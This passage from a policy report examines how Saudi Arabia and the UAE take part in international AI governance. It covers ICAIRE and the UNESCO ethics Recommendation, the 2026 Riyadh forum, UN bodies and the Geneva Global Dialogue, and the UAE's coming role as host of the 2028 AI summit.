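Most of the centre's known work is training and awareness. Asharq Al-Awsat lists three flagship projects: ELEVATE, a programme for women in AI; an International AI Olympiad; and a multilingual lexicon of data and AI terms. The lexicon could prove one of the more useful projects, because officials who draft AI rules in Arabic need agreed words for things like explainability. The centre also runs workshops on AI ethics, and Middle East AI News mentions support for North African countries that are developing AI in Arabic. Neither account gives the number of people trained or names a country that changed its policy on ICAIRE's advice.

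In a series of discussions with Arab countries, ICAIRE called for clear standards and practical measures to apply AI ethics, according to Riyadh Daily's *ICAIRE Discusses Ethical Use of AI with Arab Countries*. Together with the centre, SDAIA held an online session on deepfakes and misinformation during a UNESCO week on media literacy, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia highlights ethical AI at UNESCO week* (2025).

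ICAIRE hosted a session in Riyadh with the Saudi and Kenyan governments, Zawya reported, at which the hosts urged other countries to join a global network of centres for AI capacity-building. According to the report, the UN has endorsed the network under its Global Digital Compact, and the UN's office for digital technologies supported the session. ICAIRE was supporting a UN project with a partner outside the Arab world. If the network grows, ICAIRE is well placed to become one of its larger members because it has money, a permanent staff and UNESCO's name.

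ICAIRE also works with its Slovenian counterpart, IRCAI. In June 2026 the two centres and UNESCO asked researchers to propose papers and panels for a workshop at the Riyadh forum, according to IRCAI's *Global Forum on the Ethics of AI (GFEAI) 2026* (2026). The open call lets outside academics apply to take part without first being invited to speak.

None of these projects deals with catastrophic risk. A centre for AI ethics could reasonably reply that its job is instead to help countries apply the UNESCO Recommendation. How much that work contributes to frontier safety depends on what the Recommendation contains.

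### What the UNESCO Recommendation covers

The Recommendation dates from November 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT. IRCAI calls it the only globally agreed set of norms on AI ethics. It is not binding, but UNESCO expects its members to report on how they have applied it.

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence sets out four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusion, and peaceful, just societies. It also contains ten principles, including proportionality, safety and security, fairness, privacy, transparency, human oversight and accountability, and covers eleven policy areas, including data, education, gender, health and labour. UNESCO has built two tools to help governments apply it. Governments can use the first to assess how ready their country is for AI, based on its laws, institutions and infrastructure. They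 can use the second, an ethical impact assessment, to examine whom a particular AI system could harm and how.

Several of the Recommendation's provisions are relevant to catastrophic risk. It says that a human should have the final say where a decision would be irreversible or a matter of life and death. Developers and users should prevent unwanted harms and protect systems against attack throughout a system's life. The Recommendation also calls for systems that may threaten human rights to be tested broadly before release. A government could cite any of these provisions to justify strict rules for frontier developers.

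They would not tell it what to put in the rules. The Recommendation has no separate duties for the most capable AI models. It does not set a level of ability at which a developer should stop, and it has no provisions on AI helping someone build a biological weapon, on model theft, or on whom to warn after a serious incident. It does consider that future AI might challenge people's sense of their own agency and worth, but that concern is about human self-understanding, not mass harm.

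The text comes closest to the problem of control in its principle on human oversight, which is also its weakest part. The principle requires a person or an organisation to answer for what a system does, even when they have handed a task over to it. This is practical for a benefits office that uses software to screen claims, because an official can overrule the software. But if the operators of a frontier system lose control of it, making someone responsible doesn't give that person the means to intervene. Safety researchers are trying to develop those means.

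In fairness to the Recommendation, nobody wrote it for this purpose, and under it governments are expected to adapt as the technology changes. It is a good basis for a country that has no AI rules.

### The 2026 forum in Riyadh

Saudi Arabia's chance to widen the discussion came when the fourth UNESCO Global Forum on the Ethics of AI met in Riyadh from 14 to 17 September 2026. The Czech Republic, Slovenia and Thailand had hosted the first three. The forum was meant to advance the Recommendation in all of UNESCO's member states, according to DevelopmentAid's *The 4th Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which lists UNESCO and Saudi Arabia as joint hosts, with SDAIA and ICAIRE representing the kingdom. The press presented this as an honour from UNESCO, as in *UNESCO selects Saudi Arabia to host the most important* (2026) from UNA, the news service of the Organisation of Islamic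 Cooperation. A joint host has more say than a country that only provides the venue, but it shares control with UNESCO, which SDAIA does not have to do at its own summit.

More than 60 "ministers and international representatives" attended, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026). It is unclear how many were ministers, and some may have been officials of international organisations. Even so, the figure suggests a respectable turnout for an ethics meeting, particularly in a month when the Houthis were attacking Saudi Arabia. Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026) adds that technology firms sent representatives, but names none of them.

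Speeches at the opening on 15 September touched on the speed of AI development. Åsa Regnér, UNESCO's deputy director-general, said that governance was struggling to keep pace and that the forum would look at how to put ethical principles into practice. A week earlier, UNESCO's chief, Khaled El Enany, had said that no country could manage the problem alone, according to QNA's *Ahead of Forum Kickoff, UNESCO Chief Says AI Governance Requires Combined Global* (2026). Alghamdi proposed building on UNESCO's principles in response to worries about the acceleration of AI, according to a state news agency report in the Saudi newspaper Alyaum (2026).

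That was as close as the reported speeches came to frontier risk. Alghamdi also argued, in Xinhua's account, that countries should share principles but fit their policies to national priorities and cultures. This works for many ethical questions on which countries can reasonably differ, such as how schools should use chatbots. It works less well for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because one country's lenient rules put its neighbours at risk.

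On the same day, Alghamdi and Regnér chaired a closed meeting of ministers. Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and ICAIRE then issued a joint statement calling for stronger international cooperation so that countries develop and deploy AI in an ethical, safe and sustainable way, according to Alyaum (2026). "Safe" could mean anything from preventing faults in medical apps to preventing a loss of human control, and press summaries of the statement do not mention frontier models, dangerous abilities or tests before release.

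The list of issuers is more informative than the request itself. Two of the three are Saudi, and Alghamdi had a leading role in both, since he represented the government at the meeting and chairs ICAIRE's board. UNESCO's support carries more weight, but it came from the agency's staff, and only the General Conference can adopt a position for the member states. The list doesn't include the governments whose ministers attended or any frontier developer. By comparison, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, including the United States and China. Because the ministers met in private, outsiders can't tell whether any of them wanted stronger wording or declined to sign something.

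Saudi Arabia very probably had a hand in the text, as it co-chaired the meeting and jointly issued the statement. By Tallberg's test, though, it is hard to find a sentence that would have been different if Thailand had been the host, since any government could endorse ethical, safe and sustainable AI. Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Riyadh, Global Dialogue Advances Toward a Responsible AI Future* (2026) carried a state news agency report that described ethics during the forum "not as a constraint on innovation". That position suits a country seeking investment, but frontier safety rules do sometimes constrain innovation, for instance by delaying a model.

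ICAIRE will still be in Riyadh after the forum moves on, an advantage that only Slovenia had among the earlier hosts. The centre can continue working on whatever the ministers discussed, and the World Bank's evaluators found that convening works better when the convener stays with a subject for years. A follow-up with named countries, a timetable and some public results would be better evidence of influence than the forum itself.

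### The American withdrawal

The State Department announced on 22 July 2025 that the United States would leave UNESCO. Under UNESCO's constitution, the withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026, so the country was still formally a member when the forum met in Riyadh. One reason the department gave was UNESCO's focus on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which it called a globalist, ideological agenda. ICAIRE's work is built around those goals, and Asharq Al-Awsat lists eight that the centre supports, including women's empowerment and climate action. The present administration is therefore unlikely to make an exception for it.

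This is the second American departure in under ten years. The United States left at the end of 2018 and returned in July 2023, partly because officials worried that China was gaining influence over AI standards. The United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, therefore had no vote in 2021, when UNESCO members adopted the Recommendation that ICAIRE exists to promote. From January it will have no vote on any revision.

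American companies can deal with UNESCO even when their government is not a member. At the second forum, in Slovenia in February 2024, Microsoft, Salesforce and Mastercard were among eight companies that agreed to apply the Recommendation's principles in their work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not. The United States was a member at the time, so the likelier reason for their absence is that UNESCO has little that a frontier developer needs. It cannot license a model or block its release, and it has no technical staff comparable to those of a government AI safety institute.

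The US withdrawal from UNESCO makes this worse in one respect. While the United States is a member, its delegation can pass UNESCO texts to American regulators. Afterwards, ICAIRE would have to approach companies directly, with advice that their main regulator has chosen to ignore. SDAIA's commercial ties are a better route to these companies, since NVIDIA and Microsoft came to the kingdom to sell chips and services and did not need UNESCO to arrange it.

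The American exit may, however, strengthen Saudi Arabia's position inside UNESCO. The agency is short of money, which Digital Watch's *UNESCO Executive Board* attributes mainly to the withdrawal of some member states. Azoulay put the American share of its total budget at about 8%. UNESCO therefore has good reason to value a member that will pay for a research centre and host a forum. Saudi Arabia could gain more say over UNESCO's work on AI just as the agency loses its formal link to the government with the most authority over frontier developers.

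## How does Abu Dhabi work on AI through the United Nations and other multilateral bodies?

The UAE has taken part in most of the UN's work on AI since 2023, but other states have usually run the negotiations. The government in Abu Dhabi has convened one informal meeting of Security Council members, supplied a co-chair for a dialogue at the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, and promised $1 billion for AI in Africa. It made its strongest statement on international AI rules in a 2024 policy, but its minister did not repeat that statement when governments met in Geneva in July 2026.

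### The Security Council meeting of December 2023

The UAE was an elected member of the Security Council in 2022 and 2023. On 19 December 2023, less than two weeks before its term ended, it and Albania held an Arria-formula meeting on AI's effect on hate speech and disinformation. Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meeting on "Artificial Intelligence"* (2023) previewed the discussion that morning. Any Council member can call an Arria-formula meeting, which is informal. Outsiders may attend and speak, but the meeting cannot adopt a resolution.

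The two hosts controlled the agenda: they wrote the concept note, and Omran Sharaf, the Emirati assistant minister for science and technology, chaired with Albania's ambassador. They warned in the note that AI could intensify conflicts by spreading hatred, and that malicious actors could use it for cyberattacks and election interference. One of the note's questions, how the Council should assess the "disruptive capability" of AI, could have led to a discussion of the most capable models. The others were about women and young people, intolerant ideology, and communications by UN peacekeepers.

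In June 2023, the UAE and Britain had already co-authored Resolution 2686, in which the Security Council recognised that hate speech and extremism can contribute to conflict. In July, Britain held a high-level briefing on AI's risks to international peace and security. The December meeting covered one part of that subject.

Council members disagreed about whether they should be discussing AI. At the July briefing, Brazil argued that the General Assembly was the better forum, and Russia opposed any supranational body to oversee AI. Sharaf wanted a permissive global framework. According to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *His Excellency Omran Sharaf Participates at At a UNSC Arria-formula meeting* (2023), he argued for respecting differences so that AI could develop in its "proper national or regional context", and for avoiding economic gaps between rich and developing countries. SDAIA's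 president made much the same case for national differences in Riyadh three years later.

The meeting let the UAE put a subject of its choice before Council members for an hour or two. It produced no agreed text, and the UAE left the Council twelve days later.

### The advisory body, the General Assembly and the ITU

The UAE Government's *UAE Position on AI Policy* (2024) lists "membership" of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI among the country's international activities. Guterres appointed individuals rather than countries, and they served in a personal capacity until the body finished its work in September 2024. One of them was Omar Al Olama, the Emirati minister for AI. Because he was a serving minister, outsiders could reasonably see him as speaking for his government. Saudi Arabia had an equal claim to membership, because Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, a computer scientist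 and member of the kingdom's appointed Shura Council, also belonged to the body.

This body had more effect than any other UN venue where Emiratis have worked on AI. Its members recommended an international scientific panel, according to IISD, a Canadian research institute that tracks UN negotiations, and the General Assembly then created one. But the body published its conclusions collectively, so they don't show whether Al Olama or Al-Abdulkarim changed anything.

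The UAE has mainly played a supporting role in the General Assembly. It says it backs resolutions on "seizing opportunities for safe and responsible AI systems", wording close to the title of a resolution that the United States led and the Assembly adopted without a vote in March 2024. Its support is weak evidence of influence, because nobody opposed that text. Spain and Costa Rica steered the negotiations on the 2025 resolution that set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the Dialogue itself. These posts carry the procedural powers Tallberg describes. Three of the four countries are small and have no large AI industry, so winning such posts evidently does not depend on money or data centres.

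Thani Al Zeyoudi, the minister of foreign trade, represented the UAE at the Dialogue's launch in New York in autumn 2025, according to Aletihad's *UAE champions responsible, inclusive AI governance during landmark AI Global Dialogue* (2025). Saudi Arabia was at least as active that week. SDAIA organised an event on AI governance that the kingdom co-hosted with Kenya and the UN, Middle East AI News reported.

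Majed Al Mesmar, who heads the Emirati telecommunications regulator, co-chaired the ITU's AI Governance Dialogue in Geneva on 10 July 2025 with Anne Bouverot, the French envoy who had organised that year's Paris AI summit. The dialogue was part of AI for Good, the ITU's annual AI conference, and was separate from the UN Global Dialogue of 2026. *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) reports that the conference drew more than 10,000 people from around 170 countries.

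The resulting summary by the co-chairs is the clearest case of an Emirati official shaping a text on AI inside the UN system. But governments did not negotiate it, so it binds nobody, even politically. Al Mesmar also shared the work with an experienced French negotiator.

### The foreign policy of 2024

The UAE wrote its international position on AI in September 2024, and Cabral reported the cabinet's approval on 11 October. It makes five commitments:

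- The UAE will take part in international forums that shape future standards for AI.
- It wants transparency and "checkpoints" within AI tools, so that governments can verify that the tools meet ethical standards and act on violations.
- It supports international alliances to govern, secure and develop AI.
- It supports international rules that hold nations accountable for developing AI tools "intended to harm or destabilize nations", while keeping AI applications safe and protecting personal data.
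- It will use AI and joint research to promote peace and stability.

The fourth commitment is the most ambitious because rules that hold states accountable would need some way to establish who broke them. Most governments that host AI meetings speak instead of principles and cooperation. However, the commitment applies only when harm is intended. It would cover a state that builds an AI cyberweapon, but not a company that loses control of a model it meant to be useful, or a company whose model helps a terrorist make a pathogen. The commitment also concerns the conduct of nations, while private companies build most frontier models.

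The second commitment could apply to those companies. A checkpoint might be a test that a model must pass before release, and the policy would let governments enforce it. But the only standards the policy mentions are ethical ones, and the government did not explain who would run the checks, at what stage, or what would happen if a system failed.

Six principles accompany the commitments, under the acronym ACCESS: advancement, collaboration, community, ethics, sustainability and safety. Safety comes last and gets one paragraph, mainly about cybersecurity. As evidence of its commitment, the UAE cites its national Cybersecurity Council and its membership of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a set of countries that support the G7's voluntary guidance for AI developers. In the longer and more concrete section on advancement, the UAE promises research centres, computing clusters and "cutting-edge"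 models, and names the state-linked companies that will build them. A diplomat using this policy would find plenty to say about investment but little guidance on what to propose about dangerous capabilities.

### The $1 billion for AI in Africa

The UAE announced its largest AI aid programme at the G20 summit in Johannesburg on 22 November 2025. It is not a G20 member and attended as a guest. Reports agree on the amount, $1 billion, but differ on who made the announcement. The New Arab's *UAE announces $1 billion initiative to expand AI in Africa* (2025) names Saeed Al Hajeri, a minister of state, while the official release, PR Newswire's *UAE launches $1 billion 'AI for Development' initiative to advance digital infrastructure* (2025), credits a speech by Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, the crown prince of Abu Dhabi.

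The programme is less generous than the word "aid" suggests, because it also supports Emirati companies. The Abu Dhabi Exports Office (ADEX), which runs it with the UAE's foreign aid agency, is the export-financing arm of the Abu Dhabi Fund for Development and normally helps Emirati companies sell abroad. Its chairman, Mohamed Saif Al Suwaidi, said in the release that the initiative aimed to "empower UAE enterprises" to carry out development projects. Global Trade Alert, an independent monitor of trade policy, therefore lists the programme in *United Arab Emirates* (2025) as an export incentive for Emirati firms and classifies it as a measure that harms foreign competitors.

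Two weeks later, The National published more detail in *Adex leads joint UAE-Africa initiative leveraging AI to advance development* (2025), an article produced in partnership with the Abu Dhabi fund. It describes the $1 billion as the "projected" initial Emirati capital of a new Multilateral Innovation Fund. The new fund is to use blended finance, in which public money takes on some of the risk to attract other investors. Its managers plan zones where Emirati technology companies would work with African ministries and telecom operators on tools for schools and farms. In December 2025 ADEX still had to agree the list of projects with African governments, find co-investors and start designing the first zones, all of which it scheduled for 2026.

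On 18 November 2026, a year after the pledge, ADEX held an event in Abu Dhabi to highlight the initiative, which now covers developing countries generally with a special focus on Africa, according to CNN Business Arabic (2026). There is no confirmed figure for how much of the $1 billion ADEX has lent or spent, so for now it is safest to treat the sum as an upper limit on the export finance ADEX intends to provide.

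The money still has value to the recipients. An African ministry may care more about getting a working system than about where the supplier is based. The sum is not trivial either. In Geneva in 2026, Guterres said private investment in AI infrastructure was close to half a trillion dollars a year and called public investment in developing countries' AI capacity a rounding error by comparison. He is preparing proposals for a Global Fund for AI. The UAE already has its own programme, and ADEX keeps control of it.

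The pledge is also good diplomacy. The Group of 77, the bloc of developing countries at the UN, asked in Geneva for voluntary financing to build AI capacity. A state that offers such financing can expect goodwill when it invites governments to a summit or needs their support for a text. It is less clear whether the programme improves safety. It covers education, agriculture and infrastructure, and its published aims do not include helping African regulators test AI systems or respond to serious incidents.

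### How the UN chose its Scientific Panel

The UN designed the panel to limit governments' influence over it. Guterres issued an open call for candidates in October 2025 and received more than 2,600 applications. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies reviewed them, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. On 4 February 2026 he sent the General Assembly 40 names, and the Assembly voted on the list as a whole. The members serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029 in a personal capacity, so no government can instruct them or use them as spokespeople.

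Tuka Alhanai of the UAE is one of the 40 members. She leads research at New York University's Abu Dhabi campus on robust machine learning systems that support sensitive human decisions, and is a founding partner of Ghamut, an AI services firm, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. Robustness means a system keeps working properly in conditions its designers did not expect, so her field is among the more relevant to technical safety. The panel has no Saudi member, and the only other member from an Arab country is Mennatallah El-Assady, an Egyptian who works in Zurich. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and no country has more.

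The Emirati state news agency, WAM, ran the news under the headline *UAE joins UN independent scientific panel on AI* (Aletihad, 2026). The headline was wrong, because states cannot join the panel and the Assembly had not yet appointed anyone. The story itself was accurate. It reported that Guterres had submitted a list of experts and quoted his assurance that they would be independent of any government. Emirati diplomats have also been careful with their wording. When the panel's co-chairs briefed the Assembly in June 2026, the UAE Mission to the UN told them it was proud that "one Emirati colleague" was working with them.

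A personal mandate does not remove every suspicion of state influence. Ukraine abstained in the Assembly vote because the Russian expert, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-owned bank. Alhanai's appointment is evidence that the UAE has attracted a researcher good enough to get through a competitive selection. But because members serve in a personal capacity, the appointment does not give the Emirati government a vote on the panel's findings. Saudi Arabia therefore doesn't lose a vote by having no one on the panel.

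The appointments would probably have passed by consensus if the United States had not asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 members did not vote. Neither Gulf state voted against the list or abstained. The Inquirer reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

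The American delegate called both the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to return to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. A Gulf government can reach almost every other government through the UN, but the American position is a serious problem for any state that hopes to influence frontier AI there, because the United States has the most authority over the leading developers and has rejected the two bodies the UN created to work on AI.

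### What the two delegations said in Geneva

Saudi Arabia and the UAE had indicated their priorities in New York in June 2026, when the Assembly questioned the panel's co-chairs. The Saudi ambassador, Abdulaziz Alwasil, spoke for the Arab Group. He wanted member states to have a central role in any future arrangements and stressed each country's sovereign right to make its own AI policy, according to Riyadh Daily. He listed misinformation, deepfakes and cyberattacks as risks.

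The UAE aligned itself with that statement from its rival and added points of its own. Its priorities for Geneva were AI for development, safety and responsible use, and the rights of women, children and people with disabilities. It asked the scientists about disability, humanitarian work, and the energy and water that data centres consume, and mentioned the UN Water Conference it was to co-host with Senegal in December. It did not ask about loss of control over AI, although one of the people answering was Yoshua Bengio, who has made that risk his main concern.

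The first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July with severe risks on the agenda. The panel had already warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. In his opening speech, Guterres called for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. Ministers then had three minutes each. The UN's transcript of the plenary, *Setting the Scene*, comes from speech-recognition software and is not an official record, so individual words may be wrong.

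Abdullah Alswaha, the Saudi communications minister, spoke mostly about access. He said that two countries hold 90% of the world's computing power and intellectual property in AI, and asked whether the UN could accept such a future for its more than 190 members. He offered the kingdom as a partner in closing the gap, citing its plan for 6 gigawatts of AI capacity and its partnership with the UN on ethics. He ended by calling on governments to declare AI "an existential necessity" for people, planet and prosperity. He was using "existential" for the danger of not having AI, though in discussions of AI the word usually refers to the danger that it could destroy humanity. Okaz reported this as a call to make access to AI a human right, which may be closer to what he said in Arabic.

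Al Olama came nearer to the problem of control. After describing the UAE's ports, airlines and high rate of AI use, he observed that AI agents can now take decisions of the kind for which people call a ruler merciful or a tyrant. To avoid tyranny, he proposed three remedies taken from political history:

- Separation of powers, by which he meant that many people and not just a few should have access to AI.
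- Decentralisation, for which he cited Emirati investment in AI infrastructure in Africa and South America.
- An independent judiciary, meaning that institutions like the UN should shape AI's future and be "the custodians of where it takes us".

The first two remedies would help if the tyrant were a company or government with a monopoly on AI. They would do little about an AI system that its own operators could not stop, and wider access to a dangerous model would make misuse easier. His third remedy is more interesting because a court can make binding rulings, and he proposed this role for an organisation that the United States had just accused of overreach. But he suggested no powers, tests or limits for the UN to apply, and finished by asking the audience to be optimistic about the technology.

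Al Olama touched on loss of control as a metaphor in his plenary speech, and Alswaha did not mention it. Neither raised testing models or setting binding limits on them. They may have said more in the thematic sessions that followed.

The three-minute limit does not explain the omission, since other ministers raised the subject within it. Spain's called for independent evaluation, and Qatar's said that the dangers of insecure models cross borders. Two prime ministers, who had five minutes each, went further. Eswatini's Russell Dlamini said that AI systems must not be "permitted to determine their own growth path outside clear human authority", and asked for legal frameworks with enforceable rules that auditors could check. Luxembourg's Luc Frieden wanted governments to be ready to set binding international rules where voluntary principles fall short. These countries may have found it easy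 to say such things, since few of them would have much to enforce, but Qatar raised the subject even though it is a Gulf neighbour with similar ambitions.

According to WAM's report of his visit, published in Aletihad as *On behalf of UAE President, Omar Sultan Al Olama participates* (2026), Al Olama called for a shift from regulation to "governance of impact and outcomes", and from individual AI models to whole ecosystems of governments, industries and society. These points are not in the plenary transcript, though he may have made them elsewhere in Geneva. If this is Emirati policy, it conflicts with the frontier safety agenda, which consists largely of checks on individual models before anyone uses them. An approach based on outcomes works when regulators can correct a mistake afterwards, but correction would come too late for a catastrophe.

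According to the same report, he announced that the UAE will bring AI agents into half of its government operations within two years. The UAE may therefore be among the first states at the Dialogue to find out whether officials can keep such systems under control.

According to CADE, the co-chairs' summary lists the main themes of the two days as closing AI divides, building capacity and infrastructure, protecting human rights and children, and cooperating internationally. The Gulf speeches fit these themes well, but so did the statement of the Group of 77, whose members had been asking for the same things for years. The summary would very likely have read the same if neither Gulf minister had attended.

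SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, was also in Geneva. Between sessions he met the head of the International Labour Organization, a World Bank vice president and Germany's digital minister, and invited them to the UNESCO ethics forum in Riyadh that September, according to Asharq Al-Awsat.

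## What will hosting the 2028 AI summit let the UAE decide?

As host of the 2028 AI summit, the UAE will choose the summit's name, themes and guests, write the first draft of the declaration, and decide whether to seek separate agreements with companies. It cannot make any government or company sign, but these powers are still wider than those it has had in its UN work.

### How a government becomes host

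The AI summit series has no charter, secretariat or voting rules, so governments volunteer to host. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, South Korea and France agreed to hold the next two summits. India co-chaired the Paris summit in February 2025, where its prime minister, Narendra Modi, offered to host the next one.

Switzerland took a similar route and left a clearer record. Albert Rösti, the communications minister, expressed interest at the Paris summit, and the Swiss Federal Council announced in June 2025 that it intended to host. By January 2026 it had secured the money and worked through the preparations with India. The "final decision" would come in New Delhi the next month, according to the Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026), which does not explain who would make it or on what grounds. On 19 February the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, told leaders there that his country was ready.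 A candidate therefore seems to need a budget, the current host's cooperation and no serious objection from the other participants.

The UAE emerged as the 2028 host in the same week. Parmelin mentioned it in his own announcement, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). Two days later the Emirati state news agency, WAM, published a statement, which appears in Sharjah 24's *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026). There is little reason to doubt that the UAE will host, since another government has confirmed it. WAM also presented the news as a sign of "international trust in its balanced approach", but the process doesn't support that claim, because other governments accepted an offer without having to examine Emirati AI policy and approve of it.

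It is hard to know whether the UAE faced competition to host the 2028 summit. Candidates do not have to file public bids, so Saudi Arabia or another government could have wanted to host and dropped out without any public record.

The UAE has an unusually long time to prepare. It will have at least 22 months between the New Delhi announcement and its summit, compared with Switzerland's 16. The extra time partly makes up for hosting only once.

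### Is the UAE a co-chair of the Geneva summit?

WAM also said in its statement that the UAE will co-chair the 2027 summit with Switzerland, but the Emirati site Aljundi wrote that the two countries would co-host it. Co-hosting would be a larger role, because a co-host shares in organising the event, while a co-chair may only preside over a meeting.

The Swiss have described a smaller role for the UAE. Parmelin said in New Delhi that Switzerland looked forward to working with the UAE as the following host, and BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reports that he described it as a partner for the Geneva meeting. Later Swiss statements mostly leave the UAE out. Speaking at the New Delhi summit the day after Parmelin, Ambassador Thomas Schneider (2026), in *From New Delhi to Geneva*, promised to work with "all countries" but did not name the UAE. Rösti (2026),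 in *AI for Good Global Summit 2026*, also did not name it when he told the ITU's conference in July that Switzerland would host the next summit.

The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), published on 12 August, gives the fullest account of who does what. It assigns the preparations to three Swiss departments and overall coordination to a delegate appointed by the Swiss government. It mentions no co-chair, and neither does *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a notice published two days later by the Swiss communications office, OFCOM. digitalswitzerland's *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027* says that OFCOM and the Swiss foreign ministry launched the summit's official website.

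The Swiss also use the word "partner" freely. In October 2026, Parmelin called India a key partner for Geneva, according to Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026). India has done some visible work as a partner. The office of its government's chief scientific adviser helped organise an official pre-summit event in Bengaluru, according to Free Press Journal's *India & Switzerland Eye Stronger AI Ties* (2026).

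The Emirati claim has some precedent, since India co-chaired the Paris summit a year before it hosted its own. But France announced India's role itself. Most likely, the Swiss and Emirati governments agreed to cooperate as consecutive hosts, and WAM described this as grandly as it could. Switzerland could still ask an Emirati leader to co-chair a session. Influence over the text, however, would depend on Emirati officials working with the Swiss on the draft, which neither government has announced.

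### What a host controls

Past hosts have been free to choose their summit's subject. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI* argues that each summit so far has reflected the character of its host, and the descriptions below of what the first four summits emphasized come from it.

| Summit | Official name | Emphasis | A notable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Existential risk | A commissioned scientific report on AI safety |
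| Seoul, 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Innovation and security | Company commitments on severe risks |
| Paris, 2025 | AI Action Summit | Economic and social impact | Investment deals and a fund for public-interest AI |
| New Delhi, 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Development and inclusion | Company commitments on usage data and multilingual testing |
| Geneva, 2027 | Geneva AI Summit | Innovation and trust | Still to come |

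The name is the host's easiest choice and an early sign of its intentions. Britain put "safety" in its summit's name, and no host since has kept the word. Katharina Frey of the Swiss foreign ministry said the plain name "Geneva AI Summit" reflects Swiss neutrality, according to ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026).

A host can also change the themes. Parmelin said in New Delhi that Geneva would concentrate on AI and international law, especially commonly accepted global rules. The next day, Schneider told the same summit that Switzerland had not yet decided on a focus. Swiss officials were still stressing international law in June, but in August the government, which did not need any other state's agreement, published two priorities, prosperity and the trustworthy use of AI.

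The host also decides which events elsewhere can join the official programme. Switzerland has a series of "Road to Geneva" meetings before the summit, which organisers can apply to join. A November conference near Lausanne on dependence on American and Chinese AI was advertised as an approved part of the programme, according to C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026). A host that wanted to put loss of control over AI on the agenda could start with a few specialist meetings like this, where ministers would not yet have to take a position.

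As host, the UAE will choose whom to invite, which affects what kinds of discussion are possible. Britain kept the Bletchley summit small and invited China, despite objections from some British politicians. India's summit in New Delhi was much larger. Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit* (2026) reports more than 35,000 registrations and about 500 sessions there, with the heads of OpenAI and Google among the participants. An event of that size can include many more countries, but it is too large for negotiation, and a discussion of how a developer should respond to a dangerous test result needs only a few dozen people. The UAE could hold both kinds of meeting in the same week.

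### Drafting the declaration

If the host writes the first draft of the summit declaration, it decides what the other governments have to argue about. A government that wants to add a subject then has to persuade the rest. But the host also needs other governments to sign, and the United States and Britain refused to do so at the Paris summit in 2025.

Switzerland intends to avoid that. In *Geneva as a stage* (2026), an interview with the Swiss engineering academy SATW, Schneider said that a small country cannot impose its ideas, so Geneva will concentrate on topics with a chance of the "broadest possible consensus". He had gone further in New Delhi, saying that the Swiss would "only be the facilitators". This is a sensible way to get many states to sign a text, but it makes the summit less likely to address catastrophic risk, on which governments find it much harder to agree than on training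 and access.

President Emmanuel Macron of France took the other approach on 9 November 2026, at a meeting outside the summit series. About 50 people took part, some of them by video, including the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. They produced the Paris Call, which the French presidency published as Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The full text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), is much more specific than the Swiss priorities:

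- Governments, researchers and developers will set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models. It is to cover misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as loss of control.
- Developers will have ways to shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use.
- Signatories will share information about serious incidents, and governments will give whistleblowers confidential channels.

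By the Dutch government's count, only nine heads of state or government and nine companies signed the Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, lists six states and reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary had joined the discussion. She also points out that the text sets no shared limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked teeth.

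The UAE will face the same choice between many signatures and a demanding text. It could try to get both by offering a general declaration for all governments and a stricter one for those willing to sign it. Macron's meeting suggests that several frontier developers would sign something like the stricter one, at least while it stays voluntary.

### Scientific reports and company agreements

A host can also start work that doesn't need a consensus. The best example is the International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned at Bletchley. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and some 30 countries nominated experts to advise him. An interim version came out for the Seoul summit in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Britain hosted for two days, but delegates at each of the next three summits had a version of the report to use. The report is also good evidence of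 influence by Tallberg's test, since a host mainly interested in investment or development would probably not have asked for a report on the risks of the most capable models.

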